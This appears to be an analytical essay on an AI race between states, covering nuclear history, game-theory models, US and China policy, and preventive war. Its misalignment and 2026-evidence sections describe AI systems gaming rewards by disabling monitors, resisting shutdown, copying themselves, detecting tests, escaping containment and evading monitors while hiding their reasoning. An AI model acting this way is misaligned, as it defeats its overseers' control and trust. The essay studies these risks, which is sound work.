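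The United States had practical reasons not to attempt conquest. It had nine nuclear weapons in 1946 and 13 in 1947, according to declassified government figures. It had also sent most of its soldiers home, which left western Europe exposed to the Soviet army. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender. In Delaney's terms, the American advantage was far from overwhelming and may not have been decisive.

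Moral reluctance also mattered. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, President Truman told advisers that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. The United States supplied the city by air instead. American officials also thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following month.

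A lead in superintelligence could be easier to use than the American atomic monopoly was. Atomic bombs could destroy cities but couldn't occupy them, so using the monopoly meant mass killing. A state with superintelligence might be able to shut down a rival's laboratories without killing anyone, and a president would find that much easier to order. But Russia and China could now retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union didn't have in 1948. American restraint is also only one case, and it involved a democracy that had just finished a world war. Few people would expect Stalin to have shown the same restraint.

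### Who would give the orders

An American attack in 1948 would have needed generals to plan it, crews to fly the bombers and a Congress willing to pay for the war. An attack by an automated army would need the cooperation of far fewer people. Aschenbrenner warns that a single political leader could control robotic soldiers and police programmed for perfect obedience, which would remove the risk of coups and popular revolts. Earlier rulers depended on people who could refuse orders. The hardliners who tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

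A system that could overpower foreign armies would also give the people who controlled it an advantage over everyone else at home. Aschenbrenner discusses this mainly as a danger from dictatorships, but *The Manhattan Trap* applies it to the United States, where those people might be company executives, the head of a government project or part of the national security establishment. A successful coup would become far more likely, and democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of whoever controlled the system. A secret, hurried project would add to the danger because legislators and the public would have little chance to set rules for it.

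Amodei fears there will be too few "fingers on the button" and suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee automated weapons. He thinks democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". This exception would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He worries most about China's government, but also about democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies.

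The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the division of power between the government and AI companies is unsettled. After the two clashed over how the military could use the company's models, the government decided to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Letting a company refuse the government gives its unelected executives some control over national defence. But if companies can't refuse, and Congress and the courts set no limits, the main check on military AI is the executive branch's own restraint.

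Developers could try to train an AI to refuse illegal orders, as a soldier with a conscience might. This would work only if the people in charge could not retrain the AI or switch to another one. It would also give a very powerful system some ability to disobey its owners, which is what people worried about loss of control want to avoid.

### Allies and middle powers

Most countries will not command a superintelligence and will have to live with whoever does. Amadori, Alfour and colleagues say middle powers usually make a "Vassal's Wager", in which they side with one superpower and hope that it wins the race and then respects its allies' independence.

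The ally's wager succeeds only if four things go right. Suppose, using invented figures, that the superpower has a 60 percent chance of winning the race. If it wins, it has an 80 percent chance of having avoided a devastating war, then an 80 percent chance of keeping control of its AI, and then a 70 percent chance of respecting its allies. The ally would have about a 27 percent chance of a good outcome, and it has little influence over any of the four conditions.

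Allies would probably lose influence as the leader advanced. The United States now needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories, so the Dutch and Taiwanese governments have bargaining power. A leader whose AI could design and build replacements would have less reason to listen to them. Amodei's coalition would promise its members a share of the benefits, but they couldn't enforce that promise once the strongest member no longer needed them. Britain and France would at least have their own nuclear weapons, unlike Canada and Japan.

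### Misalignment

The leader's government can make these choices only if its AI does what the government wants. People could lose control of the AI through misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

Developers train today's AI by rewarding behaviour they like, which makes the system more likely to repeat it. They can't write goals into it directly. The reward may differ slightly from what they want, and a capable system may find an unintended way to earn it. For example, an AI rewarded whenever a monitor detected no intruders might learn to disable the monitor. Good behaviour in training doesn't show that a system has the intended goal, because many goals can produce the same behaviour. An AI that aims to help people and one that aims to pass tests will behave alike until helping people no longer helps the second one pass tests.

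A misaligned AI could harm people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues explain that more power and resources would help it achieve almost any goal, and that being switched off would prevent it from achieving most of them. A superintelligence might therefore resist correction, or use up resources that people need, in pursuit of an unrelated goal. Rendall and colleagues doubt that people could simply unplug it, since it could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade someone to leave it running.

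Rivalry between states would also give such an AI potential allies. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that the AI could send its source code to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain" and promise to help them dominate the world. A state that was losing the race might be tempted to accept.

Racing would leave less time to solve these problems. Developers would move money and computing power from safety research to making their models more capable, secrecy would keep outside experts from checking the results, and rivals would find it harder to work together on safety. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that the case for racing assumes conditions in which control would be especially hard. A small lead is likely to be decisive only if AI improves extremely fast, since rivals could match or interrupt slower progress. But if AI improved that fast, a method for controlling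 one system might fail on a much more capable successor before anyone had developed a new method. Losing control would also be especially dangerous if the AI could defeat every army.

Military use brings further risks. Much of ASI's military value would come from its ability to act without waiting for human decisions. Its owners would give it access to weapons. Training it to hack and deceive enemies would also teach it the skills it would need to evade its owners. They might also hesitate to install a reliable off switch in case the enemy found a way to use it.

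### Evidence from 2026

Nobody can test an ASI yet, but current systems show milder forms of some of these problems. Rendall and colleagues write that AI systems have knowingly broken rules designed to constrain them so that they could obtain rewards, and cite investigations of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Frontier systems can also often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how a system will behave outside the test.

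From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The incident shows that a leading developer's containment can fail, and that a company facing strong competition will sometimes stop. But OpenAI gave up little time by pausing, since eleven days is about 5 percent of a seven-month lead.

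In October, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Its best guess was still that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. This is some reassurance about those models, but very little about superintelligence, whose abilities would by definition not be limited in the same way.

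*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that developers are losing one of their main ways of supervising AI. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, so people can check it for signs of trouble. The newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what it reveals when asked to. Researchers also told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures while a monitor watched only their actions. Recent models got past the monitor more often than earlier ones had. The models were following instructions, so the test measured their ability to escape, not their inclination. The result still matters for war, because a government might give an AI very similar instructions for use against an enemy's network.

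### Sceptics

Some experts think fears of losing control are misplaced. According to a Fortune headline from October 2026, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has "zero concerns" about human extinction and calls Amodei "deluded". LeCun has long argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence, so a machine need not have it. His argument answers the fear that an AI would want power for its own sake, but an AI might also seek power as a means to another goal.

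A more optimistic view is that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is right and do it. Philosophers disagree about whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral truths, and Rendall and colleagues add that an ASI might recognise them without acting on them. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger.

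Researchers are far from agreement. In the survey of 2,778 experts, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI posed a large risk to human survival or that it posed none. The findings from 2026 strengthen the case that powerful AI will be hard to supervise, but they provide much less evidence about whether a superintelligence would have harmful goals.

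A government about to win might be unable to tell whether it controlled its AI, because a misaligned AI could obey until it was strong enough to stop obeying. Its rivals would have even less evidence. Delaney points out that an American ASI that escaped control could disempower China as well as the United States, which would be no better for China than American dominance. Doubts about whether the United States could control its AI would therefore give China another reason to stop the project.

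## Why states might race to be first

A government that isn't sure it could control a superintelligence might still build one if it is more afraid of what a rival would do with one. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that China had the best chance of overtaking the United States in AI and that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Chinese officials have reason to be afraid too, since prominent Americans openly recommend using AI to gain military superiority.

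A government that races out of fear mainly wants to avoid losing, so it would hold back if it knew its rival was holding back too. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that states are like this and put survival ahead of expansion. A government that hoped to dominate the world would race even if its rival had stopped. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because both buy chips and build data centres.

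Money is another motive. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites an estimate that AI could be worth $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year worldwide. But this is a weak reason to rush to be first, because a country earns the money over many years of using AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes five separate races, including races to develop AGI, spread AI through the economy and apply it in the armed forces. Jackson thinks a country that reached AGI second could still come out ahead if it had fewer damaging accidents.

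AI companies also race each other, whatever their governments want. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed its AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Companies can draw governments into the race too. A company that wants lighter regulation benefits if officials believe China is close behind. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

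### When racing pays

A simple game shows how these motives compete with the fear of disaster. Two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Each values winning at 10, losing at -10 and joint restraint at 4. If either races, there is a probability p of a disaster, such as losing control of the AI, and both value that outcome at -50. If there is no disaster, a state that races alone wins, and if both race, each is equally likely to win.

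Against a rival that holds back, racing pays

10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p

This is more than the payoff of 4 from joint restraint only if p is below 0.1. If the rival races, racing has an expected payoff of −50p, because the chances of winning and losing cancel out. Holding back has an expected payoff of −10 − 40p, which is worse at any p below 1.

| | Payoff if p is 5% | Payoff if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|
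| Both states hold back | 4 | 4 |
| This state races alone | 7 | -2 |
| Both states race | -2.5 | -10 |
| Only the rival races | -12 | -18 |

When p is 5 percent, each state does better by racing, whether or not the other races. Both therefore race and get -2.5 each, instead of the 4 each would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does little to prevent the race, because each state gains by breaking it even if it trusts the other completely.

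At 20 percent the game becomes a trust dilemma. A state now prefers to hold back if its rival does, and to race if its rival does. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, because neither state can do better by changing course alone. Which one they end up with depends on what each expects of the other. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is the better choice when

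4q − 18(1 − q) > −2q − 10(1 − q)

which requires q to be above about 57 percent. If p is 11 percent, only just past the threshold, q has to be above 94 percent. If p is 50 percent, 17 percent is enough.

If winning were worth 20 instead of 10, racing against a restrained rival would be the better choice until p reached about 23 percent. Making defeat worse doesn't change this threshold, because a state can't lose to a rival that isn't racing, but it raises the trust a state needs before it will hold back. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might revive the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and treat defeat as worse than a serious risk of catastrophe. When p is 20 percent, a state that valued defeat at -50, the same as disaster, would need to be 80 percent sure of its rival's restraint, up from 57 percent.

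The two governments may also disagree about p. Suppose one puts it at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent. The optimistic government will race regardless of what its rival does. If the pessimistic government knows this, it will race too, because its payoff is -10 if it races and -18 if it doesn't. Evidence that AI is hard to control can therefore stop the race only if it convinces both governments.

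### Cutting corners on safety

In this game nobody can change p, but in practice developers can lower the risk by working more slowly and carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models that choice. Several teams with different levels of capability compete to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety takes time and effort, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. The more hostile the teams are, the less each values a rival's safe victory.

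Suppose the leading team is 0.2 ahead, and its only rival sees no value in anyone else's victory. If the leader set its safety level above 0.2, the rival could overtake it by dropping nearly all of its own precautions. So the leader stays at 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the rival valued the leader's safe victory half as much as its own, it would be less eager to overtake, and the leader could raise its safety level to 0.4. Disaster is therefore more likely when the teams are hostile or the race is close, and adding teams generally makes it more likely too. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Several were run by people who dismissed safety concerns, although most of the projects probably could not afford to compete at today's frontier.

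Surprisingly, information can make disaster more likely in the model. Suppose two teams care only about winning, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, the best safety level for each is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead. That lead averages one-third, so the chance of disaster averages 67 percent. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but teams that know they are close are much more reckless, and small gaps are more common than large ones.

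This result is a problem for anyone who hopes openness will calm a race. American and Chinese developers can already test each other's public AI systems and see that they are only months apart. But the result only concerns information about how far ahead each team is. Governments could also share information about whether they are keeping an agreement, and the model can't show what effect that would have because nobody in it can agree to stop. Abraham and colleagues also point out that the model doesn't explain why anyone invests in the race.

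### Why the models disagree

*The Manhattan Trap* treats the race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather both held back than race alone. It gives each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The preference for joint restraint depends on the assumption that racing carries a high enough risk of war, loss of control or the collapse of democracy at home. In the worked game, a state has this preference when that risk, p, is 20 percent but not when it is 5 percent.

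Even on these assumptions, a state can have good reason to race. In one example from the paper, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own ASI if it races. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers just as bad, so racing is the smaller risk. An agreement could change the decision by convincing the United States that the chance of a Chinese ASI was below 10 percent, even if it didn't rule one out.

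Abraham and colleagues, who work at RAND, find that the race can be either kind of dilemma. In their model AGI will certainly arrive, and each of two countries chooses between careful and accelerated development. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B, which is smaller but still positive, because the second country can use the technology too. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c. A careful country facing an accelerating rival still has some chance, x, of finishing first. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

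(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25 percent, the left side is 2. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1, and could sustain joint caution if c is 3. The result depends on how much better it is to be first than second. If the second country can copy the first within months, as Chinese companies have often done, A is only slightly larger than B and there is less reason to hurry. If the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, A is much larger than B.

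They also consider countries that earn something from ordinary AI while waiting for AGI. With the numbers above and c at 1, suppose each country commits to one policy until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable if countries earn at least 0.11 more per round from it than from accelerating. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference must be at least 1. Cooperation is therefore harder when AGI seems close. Countries can also threaten to punish a rival that accelerates, but only if they can detect the acceleration, and the threat stops working once AGI arrives.

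Another RAND model has bleaker results. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that although the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, each does best in a single round by sabotaging the other. Adding wonder weapons, pre-emptive strikes or repeated rounds makes the contest less stable. Repeated rounds can help in Abraham and colleagues' model, probably because countries there can only speed up or slow down, whereas in Root's they can attack each other's progress. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model only when it includes the risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI, which build up over time.

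The most hopeful model is in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which examines when pausing ASI development would serve each state's own interests. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, and it measures the harm of catastrophe on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. In one case, the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about who would win. By the paper's formulas, both states then race if the harm is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they face a trust dilemma, in which each would pause only if it expected the other to pause too. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state gains less by racing when speed is less likely to decide the outcome.

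The result changes when one state is ahead. Suppose catastrophe counts as a loss of 2, and the leader's head start is slightly larger than the advantage a state gets from racing. The leader then does better by pausing, whether the laggard races or pauses. But the laggard does better by racing, because when the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing.

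In this model, two states that both "pause" are still competing, and one of them eventually wins safely, so pausing is more like a slow, perfectly safe race than a lasting ban. If careful development also carried some risk, the case for pausing would be weaker. The 15 percent figure comes from surveys of experts, who have never observed a superintelligence. Two of the seven co-authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

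Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more realistic because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until someone shows that it is safe and controllable. They also cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. But most of their examples of government action date from 2023 and 2024, before the United States changed its policy.

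### American policy

The clearest official call for a race came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *The Manhattan Trap*, written the following month, found that the recommendation had not yet affected policy much. Most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require racing to superintelligence.

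The US government has since adopted the language of racing. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. When calls for a slowdown grew in September 2026, President Trump answered, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues write that his administration has also cited the danger of falling behind as a reason not to regulate AI.

American policy has been less consistent than the rhetoric. The government relaxed its chip controls in January 2026 and tightened them in November. The relaxation would be a strange choice if the government thought a lead of a few months would decide the future of the world. Between those decisions, the White House hosted a Chinese state visit and took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. American companies are clearly racing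 one another with their government's encouragement, but the government isn't running a program of its own like the Manhattan Project.

### "We must pace the frontier"

In September 2026 the head of one of those companies called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face also alarmed him. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI. Now he believed an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

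The plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to doing this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from their governments where the law prevented such agreements. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states, if they could verify compliance.

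Amodei argued that democracies could slow AI development only by as much as they were ahead, because a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He wanted to slow down by a year or two, but the average US lead over China is seven months. Unless unreleased models make the true lead much longer, the United States would have to widen it or persuade China to slow down too.

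Amodei proposed doing both. He urged the United States not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that his measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". In the KU Leuven model, a wider lead would make it easier for the United States to pause, but would also give China more reason to race.

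Chinese critics noticed the conflict between asking a rival to slow down and trying to weaken it. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Although these criticisms appeared in state media, the conflict is real.

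Some American critics thought the plan gave AI companies too much power. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but asked whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was then ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX still responded favourably to the essay, so Anthropic's competitors didn't treat it simply as a trick to keep them behind. By contrast, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) backed Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins.

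Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it would mean for China to "lead". China might have better factories and robots while the United States had better models. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China would control its own AI. The criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would risk misalignment and that, even if they avoided it, China could dominate democracies with weapons such as AI-driven drones.

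By November, Amodei wanted laws to slow development, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed testing, outside audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states "must not" build AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint matters because Amodei's plan lowers p, but he doesn't show that p would become low enough.

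### Is China racing?

Amodei's argument depends on China continuing if the United States slows down. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, doubts that China is in such a race. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They agree that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to ASI, and add that much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies. Some of those lobbyists probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Groups with inside information and something to gain have also overstated foreign dangers in past rivalries.

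Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence (ASI) backed by more than $53 billion, according to Roussel and colleagues. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited the announcement to argue that the United States would give China an enormous advantage if it stopped alone. But just as Meta's spending doesn't show what the White House wants, Alibaba's plans don't show that the Chinese government wants to dominate the world with ASI.

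The public evidence shows that Chinese companies are trying hard to catch up, but it doesn't show a government sprint to superintelligence. Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models, which a country seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would not want them to do. But giving models away is also a good way for a country that is behind to reduce the leader's advantage. China's smaller supply of chips makes its intentions harder to judge, because its government might want to sprint but not yet be able to. The government could also be hiding a programme.

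Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe that the United States already is. In this trust dilemma, with p at 20 percent, a Chinese government that would rather hold back will still race if it sees less than a 57 percent chance of American restraint. Its estimate will depend partly on what American leaders say, and Trump has said that the United States is leading and "will continue to do so".

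## Why a state that is falling behind might attack

A government that has decided to race and finds that it is losing could accept its decline, try harder to catch up, or attack while it still has a chance of stopping the leader. An attack by one nuclear power on another looks irrational, because both would probably end up worse off than if they had made a deal. Political scientists have a theory of why governments in this position sometimes can't make such a deal.

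### Why states fight instead of settling

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained why it is puzzling that states fight. War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agreed on how a war would probably end could both do better by dividing the stakes accordingly without fighting. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney imagines a strong country with an 80 percent chance of beating a weak one. The weak country could hand over 80 percent of the expected spoils, and both would be better off than if they had fought.

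A deal to avoid war can fail because each side has private information about its own strength. Suppose each side would lose the equivalent of 15 percent of the disputed stake by fighting. The leader thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning, so it won't accept less than 60 percent of the stake. The laggard puts its own chance at 60 percent, so it won't accept less than 45 percent. These demands add up to 105 percent, so no division can satisfy both. At least one government is overconfident, but its rival can't easily correct it because each side gains by exaggerating its strength. The Soviet Union is said to have flown the same aircraft over a parade twice to make its air force look larger.

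AI is harder to assess than aircraft. Satellites can show roughly how much computing power a data centre has, but not which algorithms it is running or how capable they are. The uncertainty grows when companies don't release their best models. Delaney thinks that spies inside a rival's leading project could remove much of this uncertainty.

The other main reason deals fail is the commitment problem, which better information doesn't help solve. In Delaney's example, Ukraine might accept the loss of some territory in return for a ceasefire, but without security guarantees it could not stop Russia from attacking again a few years later to take more. A state that breaks a treaty usually loses some trade and military cooperation, but nobody could impose such losses on a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney therefore considers the commitment problem especially severe for ASI. If the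 leader could guarantee that it would share its wealth and leave other countries alone, a laggard would much prefer that to risking nuclear war.

### When a shift in power rules out peace

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows when this problem makes peace impossible. A laggard's bargaining power comes from what it could gain by fighting. If that power is about to fall, the leader can offer concessions now, but no more than everything currently at stake. The laggard has little reason to trust promises of later concessions, since the leader will have no reason to keep them. War follows if the laggard would lose more by waiting than the leader can give it today.

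A worked example shows how this happens. Let the whole stake, present and future, be worth 1, of which today's part is worth 0.1. The laggard has a 40 percent chance of winning a war now, and the war would cost it 0.15, so fighting is worth 0.25. The best peaceful offer it can expect is worth

0.1 + 0.9 × (value of fighting later)

The leader can concede everything today, but later it will concede only what the laggard could take by force. If the laggard would lose more by fighting later than it could gain, it will give in and get nothing.

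| Laggard's later chance of winning | Cost of war to the laggard | Value of fighting now | Value of the best peaceful offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.28 | Peace |
| 2% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | War |
| 2% | 0.50 | -0.10 | 0.10 | Peace |

If the cost of war is 0.15, the state that is falling behind attacks once its chance of winning a later war drops below about 32 percent. It can therefore have reason to attack even if the leader would not become invincible.

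Both governments could know that the war in the second row is wasteful. If fighting also reduces the leader's payoff by 0.15, the leader expects 0.45 from war. A permanent split that gave the laggard 0.30 and the leader 0.70 would be better for both. The laggard fights anyway because the leader could take back the 0.30 once the laggard had only a 2 percent chance of winning a war.

The speed of a state's decline matters as much as its size. Suppose the chance that the state falling behind would win a war drops from 40 percent to 32, then to 23, then to 2, with a new round of bargaining before each drop. The total decline is the same as in a single drop from 40 to 2, but the leader can offer enough at each step to prevent war, though by narrow margins. There would be time for such bargains if a lead in AI grew over decades, but perhaps not if it grew over months.

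The third row shows why nuclear weapons usually keep the peace even when power is shifting quickly. But the laggard's government must decide whether to attack based on the cost it expects. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that a government might think it could limit the fighting by using only cyberattacks or conventional weapons against the leader's AI infrastructure. It would then expect a cost closer to 0.15 than to 0.50.

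Fearon doubts that AI will shift power this far. His 2025 chapter for Perry World House argues that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, and he sees no leap in military advantage that would justify "present-day panic". If he is right, the laggard in the example would have much the same prospects later as it has now. Delaney disagrees, and puts the chance that a state which alone developed ASI would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50 percent. A reader who had spent time on the same question replied that the chance was below 10 percent. No existing evidence can settle the question, so a government deciding whether to attack would have to rely on a similar guess.

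### When preventive attack is likeliest

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, give the most systematic account of what a government would weigh in deciding whether to attack. They identify four variables: the expected shift in power, how well a preventive attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. RAND published a version of the paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

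The expected shift in power is most dangerous when it is large, fast and lasting. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explains in his newsletter (*Import AI 430*, 2025) that governments may feel they have time to catch up if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, but may not if AI improves itself and changes the military balance very quickly.

An attack is tempting only if it would prevent the decline or delay it long enough to matter. In the worked example, winning the war secures the whole stake. If the leader could rebuild its AI programme, victory might be worth only half as much. Fighting would then be worth 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.15, or 0.05, and the laggard would do better to accept the 0.10 it would get by not fighting.

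An attacker risks retaliation, lost trade and a wider war. The leading state can raise these risks by spreading its computing power over many well-protected sites, so that an attacker has to hit more targets. But Karl Mueller points out in the Perry World House collection that while conventional warfare is nearly always expensive, some ways of attacking AI need very little investment. When an attacker would spend and risk almost nothing, even a tiny chance of success can make an attack worth trying.

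The last variable covers both war and the demands a rival might make once it was stronger. Suppose the laggard's later chance of winning is 2 percent, but a restrained leader would let it keep 40 percent of the future stake. Peace is then the better choice if the laggard thinks the chance of restraint is at least 42 percent. A government convinced that its rival wants to destroy it will put that chance far lower.

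Under this framework, a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. They would also have to believe that force could stop their rival without causing a general war. Burdette and Demelash still think war is unlikely in absolute terms.

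They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One possible reason, based on the bargaining model, is that the leader has more to lose by waiting than a laggard does, and better odds if it attacks. Suppose the only state with AGI has a 90 percent chance of winning a war now, but will have a 50 percent chance once its rival has AGI too. If fighting reduces its payoff by 0.15, attacking now is worth 0.75, while the best peaceful offer is worth about 0.42. The leader's odds would be much worse against a rival with a secure nuclear deterrent.

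Some American strategists are already considering an attack on a Chinese AGI programme. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. The options it lists include strikes on Chinese data centres. An exercise is not a policy, and this one might well show how dangerous such strikes would be. But Chinese officials who read the recommendation have reason to raise their estimate of the risk of conflict.

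### Japan, Iraq and China's bomb

Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 is close to Powell's model. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect cut off its oil. Japan bought most of its oil from America, and its reserves would last two years at most. The United States had also begun an enormous shipbuilding programme. Japanese planners expected their fleet's tonnage, relative to the American fleet's, to fall from about 70 percent in 1941 to about 30 percent in 1944. Most of Japan's leaders did not think they could conquer the United States. They hoped that early victories would persuade it to negotiate, and they thought their chances would get worse if they waited.

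Japan could have escaped the embargo by withdrawing from China and Indochina, as the Americans demanded, but its leaders thought this would leave it permanently weak. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because Japan was already fighting a war of conquest, which had provoked the embargo. Chip controls are also much less urgent than an oil embargo, since China's army can operate without the newest chips. But in both cases, the state that is behind can expect its position to deteriorate on a schedule set by its rival.

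Israel took a much smaller gamble when it destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Israeli leaders feared that Iraq would use the French-built reactor to make plutonium for bombs. They wanted to strike before it contained radioactive fuel, because bombing it later could have spread contamination over Baghdad. Israel lost none of the eight F-16s it sent to bomb the reactor, and it faced little danger of retaliation because Iraq was already fighting Iran. But Saddam Hussein responded by expanding a secret programme to enrich uranium, which continued until the Gulf War of 1991.

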